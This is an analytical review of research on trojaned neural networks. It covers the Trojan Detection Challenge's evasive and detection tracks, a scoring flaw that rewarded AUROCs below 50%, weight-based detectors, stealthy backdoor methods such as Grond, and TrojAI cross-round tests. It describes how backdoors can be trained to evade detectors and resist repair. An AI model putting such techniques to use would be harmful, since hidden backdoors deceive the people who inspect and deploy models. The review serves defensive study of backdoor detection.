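The researchers trained more than 6,000 networks, in sets of 250. They used patch and blended triggers on four image datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB (German traffic signs). They also trained a separate set of clean networks as starting points for the evasive trojans.

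A real-world defender may be better off if the attacker started from a well-known public network, because the defender can subtract that network's weights, as Huster and colleagues do.

The six detectors were Neural Cleanse, ABS, MNTD and three simple ones. Acc uses only the network's accuracy on clean images. Spec stamps random triggers on images and checks whether the network's predictions concentrate on one label. Param is a logistic regression, a basic linear classifier, on summary statistics of the network's weights.

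Evasive trojans had about the same clean accuracy and ASR as standard ones, but the detectors did worse against them overall. For the competition's detection track, Mazeika and colleagues used a version of the method on all four image collections, with a test set of 500 clean and 500 trojaned networks. Neural Cleanse reached an AUROC of 73.7%, MNTD 63.4% and ABS 62.9%. These scores are well below what the same detectors usually get on standard trojans, but clearly above chance.

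The losses also made it harder to work out what a trojan does, although they weren't designed to. In the companion paper, Neural Cleanse identified the attacker's target label with near-perfect accuracy on standard trojans but near-chance accuracy on evasive ones. That result doesn't seem to carry over fully to the competition's version of the method. In the competition, Neural Cleanse identified the right label for 55.7% of the trojaned networks, far above chance with ten or more classes.

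Results were more mixed for recovering a patch's position and shape. The score is the area where the predicted and true patches overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. Neural Cleanse and ABS scored about as well on evasive trojans as on standard ones, while Param and MNTD scored lower.

Param was the exception among the six detectors. An ICLR reviewer pointed out that standard trojans evaded it better than evasive ones did, and complained that the paper didn't explain why. This is awkward because the randomization loss was designed to defeat Param.

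The way the networks are trained may explain this. Standard trojaned networks and clean ones are both trained from scratch, so their weights vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the trojan. An evasive trojan is made by training a finished network further. Extra training tends to leave traces, for instance in the average size of the weights, whether or not it adds a trojan. If Param was detecting those traces, it would also flag clean networks that an honest user had trained further, which are very common. A fair test would compare evasive trojans with clean networks that had received the same amount of extra training.

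The organizers of the Trojan Detection Challenge knew that extra training could leave traces. Their rules forbid detectors from using "loopholes" such as the counter in some network layers that records how many batches of training data the layer has processed. An attacker could easily reset that counter. But the rules allow any feature that comes from the trained weights, including one that only reflects extra training.

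### What the reviewers objected to

The reviewers' main complaint was that the paper didn't compare its method with earlier evasive trojans built for attackers who control training. Instead, it compared evasive trojans with plain patch and blended attacks, which earlier work had repeatedly found easy to detect. Those attacks need only poisoned training data, whereas the evasive method needs full control of training. The comparison therefore shows what an attacker can gain from adding the three losses, but not whether they hide a trojan better than other methods do. The reviewers also thought that some of the detectors were out of date.

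This second criticism mattered more than the first. Contestants detected the organizers' trojans far better as soon as they tried other detectors.

Another objection was that a reviewer found no explanation of how the method approximates the Wasserstein distance, which is defined using the best of all possible pairings. Pairing each network with its own starting point would partly answer this, since it gives an upper bound on the distance. It would still be unclear how loose that bound is.

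A reviewer also asked why the matching loss compares the networks' final outputs rather than, say, the layer just before them. Two networks can give nearly identical outputs while computing them differently, and a detector such as ABS examines individual neurons. The penalty on weight changes limits these internal differences, though only indirectly.

The same reviewer wondered whether a trojan that leaves a network so close to a clean one would survive if the user trained the network a bit more. Many people adapt a downloaded network to their own task this way, and they might erase the trojan without ever detecting it. A high ASR at release is of little use to an attacker if the trojan disappears before anyone uses the network. *论文阅读笔记* similarly criticises the paper for not testing such defences, and adds that it tried only two kinds of trigger.

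### The rules of the evasive track

The evasive track used only MNIST and a small five-layer network. The organizers trained 600 clean networks and divided them into three groups of 200. Contestants could download the first group. The organizers used the second to score practice submissions and the third to score final ones.

Each contestant received 200 specifications, each giving a trigger and a target label, and had to submit one trojaned network per specification, trained however they liked. Trojan Detection Challenge's *Tracks* states that the server rejected any submission whose average ASR was below 97%. The later paper by Mazeika and colleagues describes the 97% as a requirement on the trojaned networks, without mentioning an average. The difference could matter a little, because a submission with 190 networks at 99% and ten at 60% would pass under an average, and those ten weak trojans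 would probably be easier to hide.

Three detectors then scored the submission. Two, the accuracy-based and the specificity-based detector, are fixed and need no training. The specificity-based detector stamps random triggers on images of digits, averages the network's class probabilities over all the images, and computes the entropy of this average, which is highest when all ten classes are equally likely. Low entropy counts as evidence of a trojan. If a clean network's average is 10% for each digit, the entropy is 2.30. If a trojaned network classifies 30% of the images as the attacker's label and spreads the rest evenly over all ten digits, that label averages 37% and every other digit 7%, and the entropy drops to 2.04.

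The third detector, MNTD, had the advantage of learning from the submission itself. The server used five-fold cross-validation, splitting the 200 submitted networks and the 200 hidden clean ones into five parts. It trained MNTD on four parts, which held 160 trojaned and 160 clean networks, and tested it on the fifth. It repeated this until each part had been tested once, then averaged the five AUROCs.

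A submission's score was the highest of the three AUROCs, and the lowest score won. Taking the maximum makes sense because a defender can run several detectors and needs only one that works. It also stops a contestant from making up for an obvious weakness against one detector by doing well against the others.

Contestants had three months to practise, with up to five submissions a day from 19 July, before the test phase began on 17 October (Trojan Detection Challenge, *Evasive Trojans Track*, 2022). The organizer mmazeika released the specifications for the final networks in a forum post on 13 October (*Test Phase Attack Specifications Are Available!*, 2022). Each team could make five submissions in total during the test week. The leaderboard was hidden, and only a team's best result counted (mmazeika, *Test phase has started*, 2022).

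### How far detection fell

The organizers ran two baselines, one using standard trojans and the other using their evasive method without the randomization loss. They entered the second on the public leaderboard like any other submission, as Mantas mentions in *Test Leaderboards Released*. The table below gives the official scores from Mazeika and colleagues, with approximate standard errors calculated from the number of networks.

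| Submission | Highest AUROC of the three detectors | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard trojans (organizers) | 94.1% | 1.2 |
| Evasive trojans (organizers) | 73.9% | 2.5 |
| HRI, third place | 54.2% | 2.9 |
| NJUST, second place | 52.6% | 2.9 |
| Di Tang, first place | 49.3% | 2.9 |

The organizers' method lowered detection scores by about 20 points, and the contestants lowered them by about 20 more. The organizers' method used no information about the detectors. The contestants were adaptive attackers, because they knew which detectors they would face and could use the evaluation code in their starter kit to test an idea, check the three AUROCs, and try again. Their results therefore don't directly show how well their networks would evade a detector they hadn't practised on.

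Most surprisingly, the winning methods reduced MNTD's detection to chance, even though it had trained on networks from the same submission. Mazeika and colleagues believe that nobody had completely evaded MNTD in this setting before. Rajabi and colleagues had evaded only a simplified version, and on MNIST the full version had partly recovered from Sahabandu and colleagues' attack after one more round of training.

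MNTD trained on 160 trojaned networks in each round of the evasive track, while its inventors trained it on 2,048. It may have failed because nothing distinguishes the trojaned networks from clean ones, or because 160 examples are too few to learn a faint difference, and the track's results don't show which. The distinction may not matter to an attacker, since few defenders will ever have even 160 labelled networks from that attacker. But it makes MNTD's failure much weaker evidence that the trojans are undetectable than it first appears.

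### The flaw in the scoring

A detector with an AUROC well below 50% can still expose trojans, because a defender can reverse its scores and turn 30% into 70%. The official score didn't account for this and rewarded lower AUROCs.

MNTD was harder to exploit in this way because it was retrained on every submission and could learn which direction indicated a trojan, while the accuracy-based and specificity-based detectors were fixed. The accuracy-based detector presumably rated less accurate networks as more likely to be trojaned, so a team could push its AUROC below 50% by making trojaned networks slightly more accurate than clean ones. A team could do the same to the specificity-based detector by training its trojaned networks to spread their answers more evenly than clean networks do when an image carries a random trigger.

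Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge the problem and write that it gave contestants an incentive to go below 50% on both fixed detectors. A corrected score replaces each detector's AUROC, A, with

max(A, 1 − A),

and then takes the highest of the three values as before. The two invented submissions in this table show what changes.

| Submission | MNTD | Accuracy-based | Specificity-based | Official score | Corrected score |
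|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 51% | 50% | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| Second | 50% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 70% |

The second submission wins under the official rule, even though a defender who reversed the accuracy-based detector's scores would rank a trojaned network above a clean one 70% of the time. The first submission wins easily under the corrected rule.

Pushing the fixed detectors below 50% can improve a team's score, even though only the highest AUROC counts and MNTD's would usually stay near 50%. This is because the AUROCs vary by chance. If no detector can tell 200 trojaned networks from clean ones, each of the three AUROCs will be around 50%, with a standard error of about 2.9 points. The highest of the three is usually above 50%, and it averages about 52.5% if they are independent. If a team pushes the two fixed detectors down to 30%, its score becomes MNTD's AUROC alone, which averages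 50%. So a team that had hidden its trojans perfectly could still improve its score by about 2.5 points by making them more visible to a defender who reverses the fixed detectors' scores.

The official results list only each team's highest AUROC, so the corrected scores can't be recovered from them. A team at 52.6% might have three AUROCs close to 50%, or it might have MNTD at 52.6% and the other two far below. But Mazeika and colleagues report that all the winning methods still did better than the baseline trojans after the correction. If they mean their evasive baseline, and if its own corrected score was still 73.9%, then no fixed detector scored below 26.1% on any winner's trojans. Even then, a winner could have a corrected score of 70%, which would beat the baseline but would be a poor basis for claiming that its trojans had become undetectable.

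MNTD's fall to chance is the part of the result that survives best, since reversing the scores gains the defender nothing there.

The correction also introduces a small upward bias, because it turns every deviation from 50% into a deviation upwards, including those that come from luck. Perfectly hidden trojans would get a corrected score of about 54% on average, so the right baseline for this score is 54% rather than 50%.

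### How much of the ranking is luck

The standard error of 2.9 points comes from a textbook formula. For a detector that is no better than chance, tested on m clean and n trojaned networks, the standard error of the AUROC is

√((m + n + 1) / (12 × m × n)).

With 200 of each, this is √(401 / 480,000), or 0.029, which is 2.9 points. MNTD's standard error is about the same. Each of its five test parts has 40 clean and 40 trojaned networks, which gives a standard error of 6.5 points, and averaging the five results reduces it to 2.9 points if they are roughly independent. The random starting values in MNTD's training add some noise that the formula leaves out.

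First and third place are 4.9 points apart. All teams faced the same clean networks, so some of the luck is shared and cancels when two teams are compared. Depending on how much cancels, the standard error of the difference is between 2.9 and 4.1 points. The gap is therefore 1.2 to 1.7 standard errors, and researchers usually want about two before they take a difference seriously. The gaps between neighbouring places, 3.3 and 1.6 points, are even less meaningful.

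The rules added more luck because only the best of five submissions counted. A team that trained five separate sets of networks with the same method could expect its best set to score two or three points below the average of the five. This gave it an advantage over teams that didn't submit five different sets, and the advantage is about as large as the gaps in the ranking. Hiding the leaderboard prevented teams from adjusting their networks to the test results, but it didn't remove this advantage.

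So there is no good reason to think that Di Tang's method hides trojans better than NJUST's or HRI's. But the overall fall in detection is too large to be explained by luck or by the choice of the best submission. Detection was 94.1% for standard trojans and 39.9 points lower for the third-placed team's, a difference of about 13 standard errors. The third-placed team's trojans also scored 19.7 points below the organizers' evasive baseline, a difference of more than five standard errors. However, because of the scoring flaw, the official numbers may exaggerate how well the contestants' trojans were hidden.

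### The detectors that the score left out

The evasive track used three of the six detectors in the companion paper. It left out Neural Cleanse, ABS and Param, and Param is the only one of the six that uses a network's weights directly. A contestant could therefore leave any trace in the weights without losing points, as long as it didn't change the network's outputs. The organizers' baseline omitted the randomization loss, which was meant to hide such traces.

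A score near 50% therefore shows only that MNTD, trained on 160 examples, and two simple tests couldn't find the trojans. It puts a low upper limit on the worst-case performance R(D) of these three detectors, two of which were never serious candidates for use on their own. The contestants had trained against these three and had no reason to try to evade any others. Within weeks, competitors' detectors separated new trojans made with NJUST's method from clean networks with an AUROC of 100%.

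## The final round: new detectors against the evasive trojans

For the final round, the organizers, Mazeika and colleagues, trained 1,000 new MNIST networks, half of them trojaned, for competitors to score. They made the trojans with the method of NJUST, the team that came second in the evasive track, and divided them equally between patch and blended triggers. They had originally planned to use the winning team's method, and the Trojan Detection Challenge's *FAQ* excluded that team from the final round's prizes to avoid an unfair advantage. They give no reason for the change. The change probably didn't make the trojans much easier to find, since luck could account for the gap between first and second place. It also let Di Tang, the winner of the evasive track, enter the final round and try to detect another team's trojans.

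### What competitors could see and change

Competitors received the networks without labels or a new training set. In mmazeika's *Final Round Dataset* (2022), the organizers explain that they wanted to evaluate existing detectors and see how a change in the attack distribution affected them. Only the method of planting the trojans changed, while triggers and target labels came from the same distribution as before.

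Competitors also had labelled networks from the detection track, an earlier contest for detectors. That track's training set contained 250 MNIST networks, half of them trojaned with a version of the organizers' evasive method. Competitors could therefore train a detector on one family of evasive trojans before the final round tested it on another.

The final-round networks appeared online on 1 November 2022. Submissions opened a day later and closed that Friday, according to mmazeika's *The Final Round has started* (2022). As in the earlier test phase, each team could make five submissions, only the best one counted, and the scores stayed hidden, so no team could tune its detector to the true labels.

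It is less clear whether teams could tune their detectors to the networks themselves. Trojan Detection Challenge expected them to use their earlier methods "without modification", but the competition's general rules let detectors use statistics computed over a whole unlabelled test set, and give clustering and pseudo-labelling as examples. In pseudo-labelling, a detector scores all the networks, treats its surest guesses as true labels, and trains again on those networks. Suppose a detector at first scores the trojaned network higher in 90% of trojaned-clean pairs. Its 100 highest-scoring networks will then be nearly all trojaned and its 100 lowest nearly all clean, which gives it 200 fairly reliable examples for learning the new attack without any true labels.

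A detector that learns this way is no longer fixed, although it has less information than a detector retrained with correct labels. The technique also needs many networks from the same attacker, which a buyer checking one download doesn't have. Mazeika and colleagues don't report whether any winning team used it. They checked the winners' code by hand for rule violations, but using this technique would not have broken the rules.

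### The scores

The table gives AUROCs for the three baseline detectors and for every team that reached the top three in either contest.

| Detector | Detection track, four image collections | Final round, MNIST only |
|---|---|---|
| ABS | 62.9% | 49.0% |
| MNTD | 63.4% | 49.8% |
| Neural Cleanse | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| HRI | 99.5% | outside the top three |
| QCRI | 99.96% | outside the top three |
| Exness | 99.98% | 99.7% |
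| IUB | outside the top three | 100.00% |
| Di Tang | outside the top three | 100.00% |

With 500 networks of each kind, the final round had 250,000 pairs of one trojaned and one clean network. A score of 100.00% means at most a dozen pairs were in the wrong order, and 99.7% means about 750 were. The standard error for a detector at chance is 1.8 points, so ABS and MNTD did no better than guessing. Neural Cleanse was clearly above chance but too weak to be much use.

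Exness is the only team in both top threes, so its scores are the best available measure of how much harder the new planting method made trojans for a good detector to find. The number of pairs it ranked wrongly rose from about 50 to about 750, which lowered its AUROC by only 0.3 points. The comparison is rough, because the detection track covered four image collections and the team may have changed its detector in between.

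Two of the baselines may have performed worse than their inventors' versions would have. In mmazeika's *Primary Round Concluded* (2022), the organizers say that they rewrote Neural Cleanse in a different programming framework and adapted ABS to the competition's networks, because the available code handled only certain architectures. They had not yet asked the original researchers to check either version. Still, better code seems unlikely to have closed a gap of 40 or 50 points.

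The detection track had already produced a gap nearly as large. Its competitors were building retrained detectors, because they had labelled examples of the same kind of trojan they faced in the test. MNTD could learn from the same examples but reached only 63.4%, so the winners' advantage must have come from what their detectors examined or how they learned from it.

### Detectors that read the weights

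MNTD sees only a network's outputs. Two of the most successful teams, Exness and IUB, built detectors that work directly on the weights.

The Exness detector computes summary statistics for each layer's weights, joins them into one list, and fits a simple regression model to the lists from clean and trojaned networks. For example, a tiny layer with the weights −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.22. If planting a trojan pushes the outer two weights to −0.4 and 0.4, the mean stays at 0 but the standard deviation rises to 0.29. Reordering the weights doesn't change these statistics, so it doesn't matter where each network stores a feature. Using a few statistics per layer instead of all the weights also leaves the regression with far fewer numbers to fit, which helps when there are only 250 labelled networks of each type.

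Mazeika and colleagues say this approach worked well on the MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks, but they don't claim the same for the vision transformers trained on German traffic signs. Exness also used trigger inversion, and most of the winning teams combined different methods for different kinds of network. Exness' own account, *What stands behind winning the Trojan Detection Challenge featured on the NeurIPS* (2022), describes three successive approaches, with competitors catching up after each of the first two. The team could follow its progress on a public validation leaderboard, so it developed its detector with months of feedback on the organizers' trojans.

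IUB instead used a deep time-series classifier, which normally works on readings taken one after another, such as a heartbeat trace. IUB gave it the network's parameters in the order they are stored. Neighbouring weights often belong to the same filter or neuron, so a classifier that looks for local patterns can pick up information that whole-layer averages lose. Mazeika and colleagues describe no method for Di Tang, although NeurIPS's *Descriptions of winning methods* (2022) lists a slot for talks by both first-placed teams in the final round. It is therefore unclear whether both perfect scores came from weight analysis.

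Mazeika and colleagues call the success of these methods surprising, given how many parameters a network has. There was a hint of it in their companion paper, though, where Param, a close relative of the Exness detector, did better on evasive trojans than on standard ones.

### A linear classifier on the same networks

Huster and colleagues later tested their linear weight classifier on the detection track's labelled networks. For each image collection, they trained the classifier on 90% of the 250 networks, tested it on the rest, and averaged the AUROC over several random splits. They did this both with the weights in their original positions and with each tensor's weights sorted by size.

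| Networks | AUROC, original positions | AUROC, sorted weights |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 54% | 87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 71% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 100% |
| GTSRB | 44% | 90% |

Sorting the weights made the difference on three of the four collections. A sorted list of weights describes their distribution in full, so it gives the same kind of information as the Exness team's summary statistics, but in finer detail. Two methods developed separately detected the evasive trojans from the distribution of the weights, which makes it less likely that Exness won because of some peculiarity of its design.

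The classifier scored 87% on MNIST, well below the 99.7% and 100% that the final round's leading teams scored on the same type of network. Huster and colleagues used one setting for all four collections, whereas the competitors could tailor their detectors to each. Huster and colleagues also tested only on the organizers' trojans, so their result doesn't show whether a purely linear method would catch NJUST's.

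The same method did well in several rounds of the TrojAI challenges. It reached AUROCs of 96% and 99% in two rounds of image networks, 97% in a round of language networks, and 100% and 89% in two rounds of networks trained by reinforcement learning. But in a round of object detectors where the training and test networks had different triggers and distributions, its AUROC fell to 52%, while a competing method based on trigger inversion reached 93%. Huster and colleagues say that the classifier needs enough representative training networks, generally about 50.

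They also suggest that weight analysis may work poorly on networks much larger than their task requires. In a round of language networks with three kinds of task, it did better on the less complex question-answering networks. A network with spare capacity may store a trojan without disturbing the weights it uses for its ordinary task. The competition's five-layer MNIST networks may have been an easy case for this kind of detector, although digit recognition also requires little capacity.

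### A trojan or a trace of extra training

Param and the winning detectors may have picked up traces of extra training rather than trojans. The organizers made the detection track's trojaned networks by training clean networks further, and Mazeika and colleagues don't mention giving the test set's clean networks matching extra training.

Suppose a detector gives a score of 1 to every network that had extra training and 0 to every other network. If only the trojaned networks in the test set had extra training, the detector's AUROC would be 100%. If half of the clean networks had extra training too, each trojaned network would score higher than half of the clean networks and tie with the rest. AUROC counts a tie as half, so it would drop to 75%. If all of the clean networks had extra training, it would be 50%.

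One result from Huster and colleagues makes this possibility harder to dismiss. Their linear classifier reached 100% on CIFAR-100 with the weights in their original positions, even though the clean networks began from different random values. A trojan that relied on a few hidden units would appear in different places in such networks, so the classifier could succeed only if clean and trojaned networks differed on average in a way that many units share, such as slightly smaller scale parameters throughout a layer. Extra training could easily cause such a drift, but a trojan could too, so the result is only suggestive.

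The organizers had already missed at least one unintended difference. In July, mmazeika (2022), in *Addition to the competition rules & new validation set*, reported that a participant had found a loophole in the detection track's validation networks. The organizers then added their ban on loopholes and replaced the set. MNTD's AUROC was nine points lower on the new networks, and the organizers attributed the drop to random variation in the triggers and target labels. That seems large for chance, since two sets of 1,000 networks should typically differ by about two and a half points if each trigger is drawn independently. The first set may have had another difference between clean and trojaned networks that affected their outputs.

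Other results suggest that the detectors found more than signs of extra training. In the competition's target label track, competitors had to identify the label each trigger produced. Signs of extra training would not have helped, because every network was trojaned and the organizers had trained them all in the same general way. The HRI team identified the correct label for 98.6% of the networks, and the second and third teams did so for 96.2% and 95.5%. Random guessing would be right about 6% of the time across the four image collections. The organizers' evasive trojans must therefore have left traces that depended on their target labels and that competitors could find.

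A defender could often work out what a trojan did, but recovering its trigger was harder. The best team's predicted patches had an average overlap score of only 28.4% with the real ones, up from 6.6% for the best baseline.

Weight analysis also works when both groups of networks have had the same kind of training. Huster and colleagues trained 400 networks from scratch on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, and planted trojans in some. With sorted weights, 20 networks were enough to train a classifier with an AUROC above 95%. When they trained the classifier on one of their two triggers and tested it on the other, its AUROC was between 83% and 100% across the four combinations of trigger and network type. In the TrojAI rounds for image and language networks, both clean and trojaned networks were public pretrained networks that had been trained further. The Fashion-MNIST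 trojans were standard ones, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a well-hidden trojan changes the weights.

It remains unclear whether the perfect scores in the final round came from the trojans, from extra training, or from both. Mazeika and colleagues don't describe NJUST's training procedure, so it isn't certain that NJUST's trojans began as finished clean networks, although contestants in the evasive track received 200 clean networks they could have started from. There was also no target label contest for NJUST's trojans.

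A control experiment could settle this. The organizers could train clean networks further for as long as the trojaned ones, with the same losses except the one that plants the trojan, and count how many the winning detectors flag. To repeat the original test as well, outside researchers would need the final-round networks' labels. In a forum thread, rmb8's *Full dataset release after competition close* (2022), an organizer promised to release the true labels, but another user was still asking for them in November 2023. The competition's website announced the validation labels in February 2023, but Huster and colleagues wrote a year later that only the training networks had labels.

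### What follows from the defenders' success

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a trojan's success against existing detectors is no strong assurance that it will evade new ones. Taken literally, this claim needs only one clear example to support it, and the detection track provides one. The baseline detectors did poorly against the organizers' trojans, but three teams then detected those trojans almost perfectly. The extra-training problem weakens this example somewhat, but the target label results show that the trojans themselves left detectable traces.

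They also suggest that planting a trojan without leaving a large mark on the parameters may be difficult, and call this good news for defenders. The final round gives this claim much less support. NJUST had tried to evade only detectors that ignore the weights, so finding traces of its trojans in the weights doesn't show that such traces are hard to avoid. The organizers' own method did penalize moving each network's weights away from their starting values, so its failure to hide the trojans is slightly stronger evidence. But it didn't try to make the weight statistics of trojaned networks, as a group, match those of clean ones.

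The defenders also moved last. NJUST had finalized its method before its trojans faced the competitors' weight-based detectors, and it had no chance to respond. Sahabandu and colleagues' experiments with MNTD show how much the order of moves can matter. The organizers' reasoning applies equally to defenders, so a detector's perfect score against existing trojans is no strong assurance that it will catch a trojan trained against it.

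### Trojans designed to hide in the weights

An attacker's obvious next step would be to train trojans to evade a weight-based detector. This looks feasible, at least if the detector is fixed. A regression on most common summary statistics is differentiable, so an attacker with a copy of the detector could add its score to the training loss, as the inventors of MNTD did with their own detector. A retrained detector would probably be harder to evade.

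The organizers' randomization loss was an early attempt to hide trojans from weight analysis, but it failed against Param. Later attacks on DFBScanner, which examines a network's final classifying part, had some success.

In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu and Koffas (2025) found that 12 earlier attacks, many designed for stealth, concentrated the trojan in a few neurons that responded unusually strongly to the trigger. Their own attack, Grond, uses a faint pattern over the whole image as its trigger and repeatedly weakens the most sensitive neurons during training. This forces the network to spread the trojan over many neurons, so that none stands out.

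Most of their tests concern repair, in which a defender tries to remove a trojan by pruning suspicious neurons or training the network further, without first establishing that the network has one. On CIFAR-10, the average ASR of a BadNets trojan fell from 100% to 33.9% after four kinds of pruning and to 29.8% after five kinds of further training. Grond's ASR started at 98.0% and still averaged 91.7% after the same pruning and 93.4% after the same further training. Grond's resistance to repair depended on weakening the sensitive neurons. On one larger type of network, a repair method called FT-SAM reduced the ASR to 2.4% without this step and to only 92.0% with it.

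To test detection, Xu and Koffas trained 20 Grond networks at each of three poisoning rates (the share of training images that carry the trigger) and ran five detectors on them.

| Detector | Caught at 5% poisoning | Caught at 1% | Caught at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 5 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| TABOR | 5 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| FeatureRE | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
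| UNICORN | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| BTI-DBF | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

All five detectors use some form of trigger inversion. The figures cover only Grond networks, so they include no detection rate for ordinary trojans or false-alarm rate for comparison. The zeros for UNICORN are also hard to interpret, because Xu and Koffas say it tends to report every class as a target, even on clean networks.

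None of the five is a classifier trained on the weights of labelled networks, the type of detector that did so well in the competition. "Stealth in parameter space" therefore means here that a trojan survives repair and has no conspicuous neurons. Those properties might help a trojan evade a weight classifier, but the method could also make it easier to detect. The method weakens a sensitive neuron by replacing its weights with the layer's average, and a detector that sorts the weights might detect too many values near that average.

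Newer work has the same gap. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) hide a trojan by making small changes to some of the weights and covering them with random noise. Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN had an average advantage of 0.12 against it, where 0 is guessing. They also give a proof that covers detectors that read the weights, but it compares the trojaned network with a clean network that has had similar noise added. A classifier trained on ordinary clean networks might detect the noise instead, much as the competition's detectors may have detected extra training. The attack also lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8 points, which some buyers would notice.

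*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports another trojan planted directly in the weights, whose ASR stayed high under every defence and detection method tested. A high ASR doesn't show that the trojan evaded detection, though, because a trojan can still work in a network that a detector has flagged.

None of these three attacks has a reported before-and-after AUROC for a weight classifier like those Exness or Huster and colleagues built. A useful experiment would train trojans against such a classifier, measure the classifier's AUROC on them before any retraining, and then retrain it on labelled samples of the new trojans and clean networks given the same amount of extra training.

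## Leaderboard detectors tested on other populations of networks

In the 2022 final round, competitors' detectors were tested on an attack distribution they hadn't been trained on, and the best still detected nearly every trojan. The US government's TrojAI programme allows more than this single change of population, because each of its rounds had its own networks and its evaluators kept the submitted detectors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports how detectors from one round performed when the evaluators ran them on networks from another.

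We learn more from a bad result in such a test than from a good one. A bad result puts an upper bound on a detector's worst-case performance R(D), because an attacker can make the organizers' trojans too. A good result shows only that the detector handled a change that nobody chose to exploit its weaknesses. Suppose there are 20 ways to plant a trojan and a detector fails on one of them. A new round that picks a way at random will not expose the failure 19 times out of 20, but an attacker who tries all 20 will find it.

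### Detectors from one round, networks from another

The evaluators used three rounds of image classifiers, round 2 (August 2020), round 3 (December 2020) and round 4 (February 2021). They ran each round's detectors on the networks from all three rounds. They couldn't test more widely because a detector built for image classifiers can't process other kinds of networks, such as language networks.

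They measured performance by cross-entropy, which penalizes a detector more heavily the more probability it gave to the wrong answer. Lower scores are better. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69, and the target for these rounds was about 0.345. Reese and colleagues show the results as heat maps and describe them in words, and the table condenses those descriptions.

| Team and round of the detectors | On round 2 networks | On round 3 networks | On round 4 networks |
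|---|---|---|---|
| Purdue–Rutgers, round 2 | good | carried over a little | poor |
| SRI, round 2 | good | carried over a little | carried over a little |
| UCSD, round 3 | poor | good | poor |
| SRI, round 3 | a little better than UCSD | a little worse than UCSD | a little better than UCSD |
| Purdue–Rutgers, round 3 | good for several submissions | good | not good |
| SRI, round 4 | not good | not good | good |
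| Purdue–Rutgers, round 4 | good | fair | good |

The Purdue–Rutgers detectors worked on more rounds as the programme went on, which Reese and colleagues count as a success, but all the improvement was on earlier rounds. By round 4, the team had already worked with networks from rounds 2 and 3, so good results on those rounds show that the team had kept what it knew. A buyer needs a detector that works on trojans its developers have not seen. The closest test of that is to run a detector on a later round, and none of the table's seven results from such tests is good.

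This was not visible in the leaderboard scores. Purdue's trigger inversion method had AUROCs of 91%, 92% and 90% in rounds 2, 3 and 4, and SRI's had 88%, 91% and 93%. The teams submitted new detectors each round, after studying labelled networks from that round, so these scores don't show that either method could handle new kinds of trojan without retraining. The poor scores came from fixed detectors.

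The heat maps may exaggerate the failure, because cross-entropy penalizes inaccurate probabilities even when a detector ranks the networks correctly. A detector that gives every trojaned network in a new round a probability of 0.99 and every clean one 0.9 has an AUROC of 100%, but its cross-entropy is 1.16, much worse than guessing. Teams in the programme worked hard on their probabilities for this reason. In round 11, one team cut its cross-entropy from 0.35 to 0.26 while its AUROC rose only from 95.9% to 96.6%. Some of the detectors that failed on other rounds may therefore have kept some ability to rank trojaned networks above clean ones, and AUROCs for the same runs would show how much.

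### Why the holdout sets gave no warning

TrojAI took precautions against detectors that had only memorized their examples. Teams trained detectors on one set of networks and submitted them to a server, which scored them on a hidden test set. During development, teams never received results from a separate holdout set. Detectors tuned to the test set through repeated submissions would do better there than on the holdout set.

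The evaluators checked this on round 4 and found no such gap, but detectors often did better on the training networks. The first Purdue–Rutgers submission did poorly. The next three did very well on the training networks but badly on the test and holdout sets. The fifth did worse on the training networks but better on the other two sets, and it was the one that reached the round's target.

The teams' scores held for new networks from the same round. But the test and holdout sets came from the same attack distribution, with the same kinds of trigger and the same training procedures. Such a holdout set can therefore reveal whether a detector has memorized particular networks, but not whether it has specialized in that round.

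### Which networks the detectors get wrong

Rounds differ in many ways at once, so the heat maps can't show which difference caused a failure. In a second analysis, the evaluators looked within rounds. They took the better detectors, usually those with an AUROC of at least 85% and a cross-entropy below 0.5, and fitted a decision tree for each one. The tree used a series of yes-or-no questions about a network's properties to predict whether the detector would classify that network correctly. The evaluators then estimated how much each property contributed to the prediction.

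Detection rates often depended heavily on the kind of trojan. In round 10, which used networks that locate objects in photographs, 70 detectors correctly classified 67% of the networks whose trojans caused misclassification. The report gives a figure of 89% for all other networks, including clean ones. Its other figures imply that the detectors caught about 93% of the remaining trojaned networks. The organizers used equal numbers of these two groups of trojaned networks, so the average detection rate across them was 80%. An attacker could lower that to 67% by planting only misclassification trojans, without knowing anything about how the detectors worked.

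The same calculation gives a larger gap for a 2021 round of networks that pick out names in text. Detectors caught 47% of the networks with one type of word trigger and about 87% of those with other triggers.

Triggers that cover a whole image can be easier to find than small ones, depending on the detector. Some trojans in round 11 responded to an Instagram-style colour filter, and detection accuracy was more than 20 points lower on trojaned networks without a filter trigger. Liu and colleagues saw the opposite with Neural Cleanse, which was worse at finding larger triggers.

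Reese and colleagues also conclude that detectors are often insensitive to a network's architecture if that architecture is well known. This holds for averages over many detectors, but an attacker may face only one. In round 11, the detectors from one Indiana University team correctly classified 95% of ResNet50 networks but only 67% of networks with the smaller MobileNet v2 architecture. Rounds with few output classes were also harder. Within round 11, accuracy was 76% on networks with fewer than 15 classes and 87% on the rest.

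Other conclusions reverse from round to round. Trojaned networks with lower accuracy were harder to detect in round 4, but those with higher accuracy were harder to detect in round 11. The report also contradicts itself about the share of training images that carried the trigger in round 4, stating in one place that a larger share made detection harder and in another that a smaller share did.

The evidence on weak trojans is just as mixed. In a round of language networks, detectors caught 90% of the trojaned networks that performed best on triggered inputs and 72% of the others. In round 10, which used object-detection networks, the rates were 88% and 75%. Round 13 also used object-detection networks, but the pattern reversed, with detectors catching 72% of the networks that performed best on triggered inputs and 91% of the others. These performance measures are close to ASR but not identical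 to it. The rounds don't settle whether a trojan with a low ASR is harder to find, as one might expect because the network has learned it less thoroughly.

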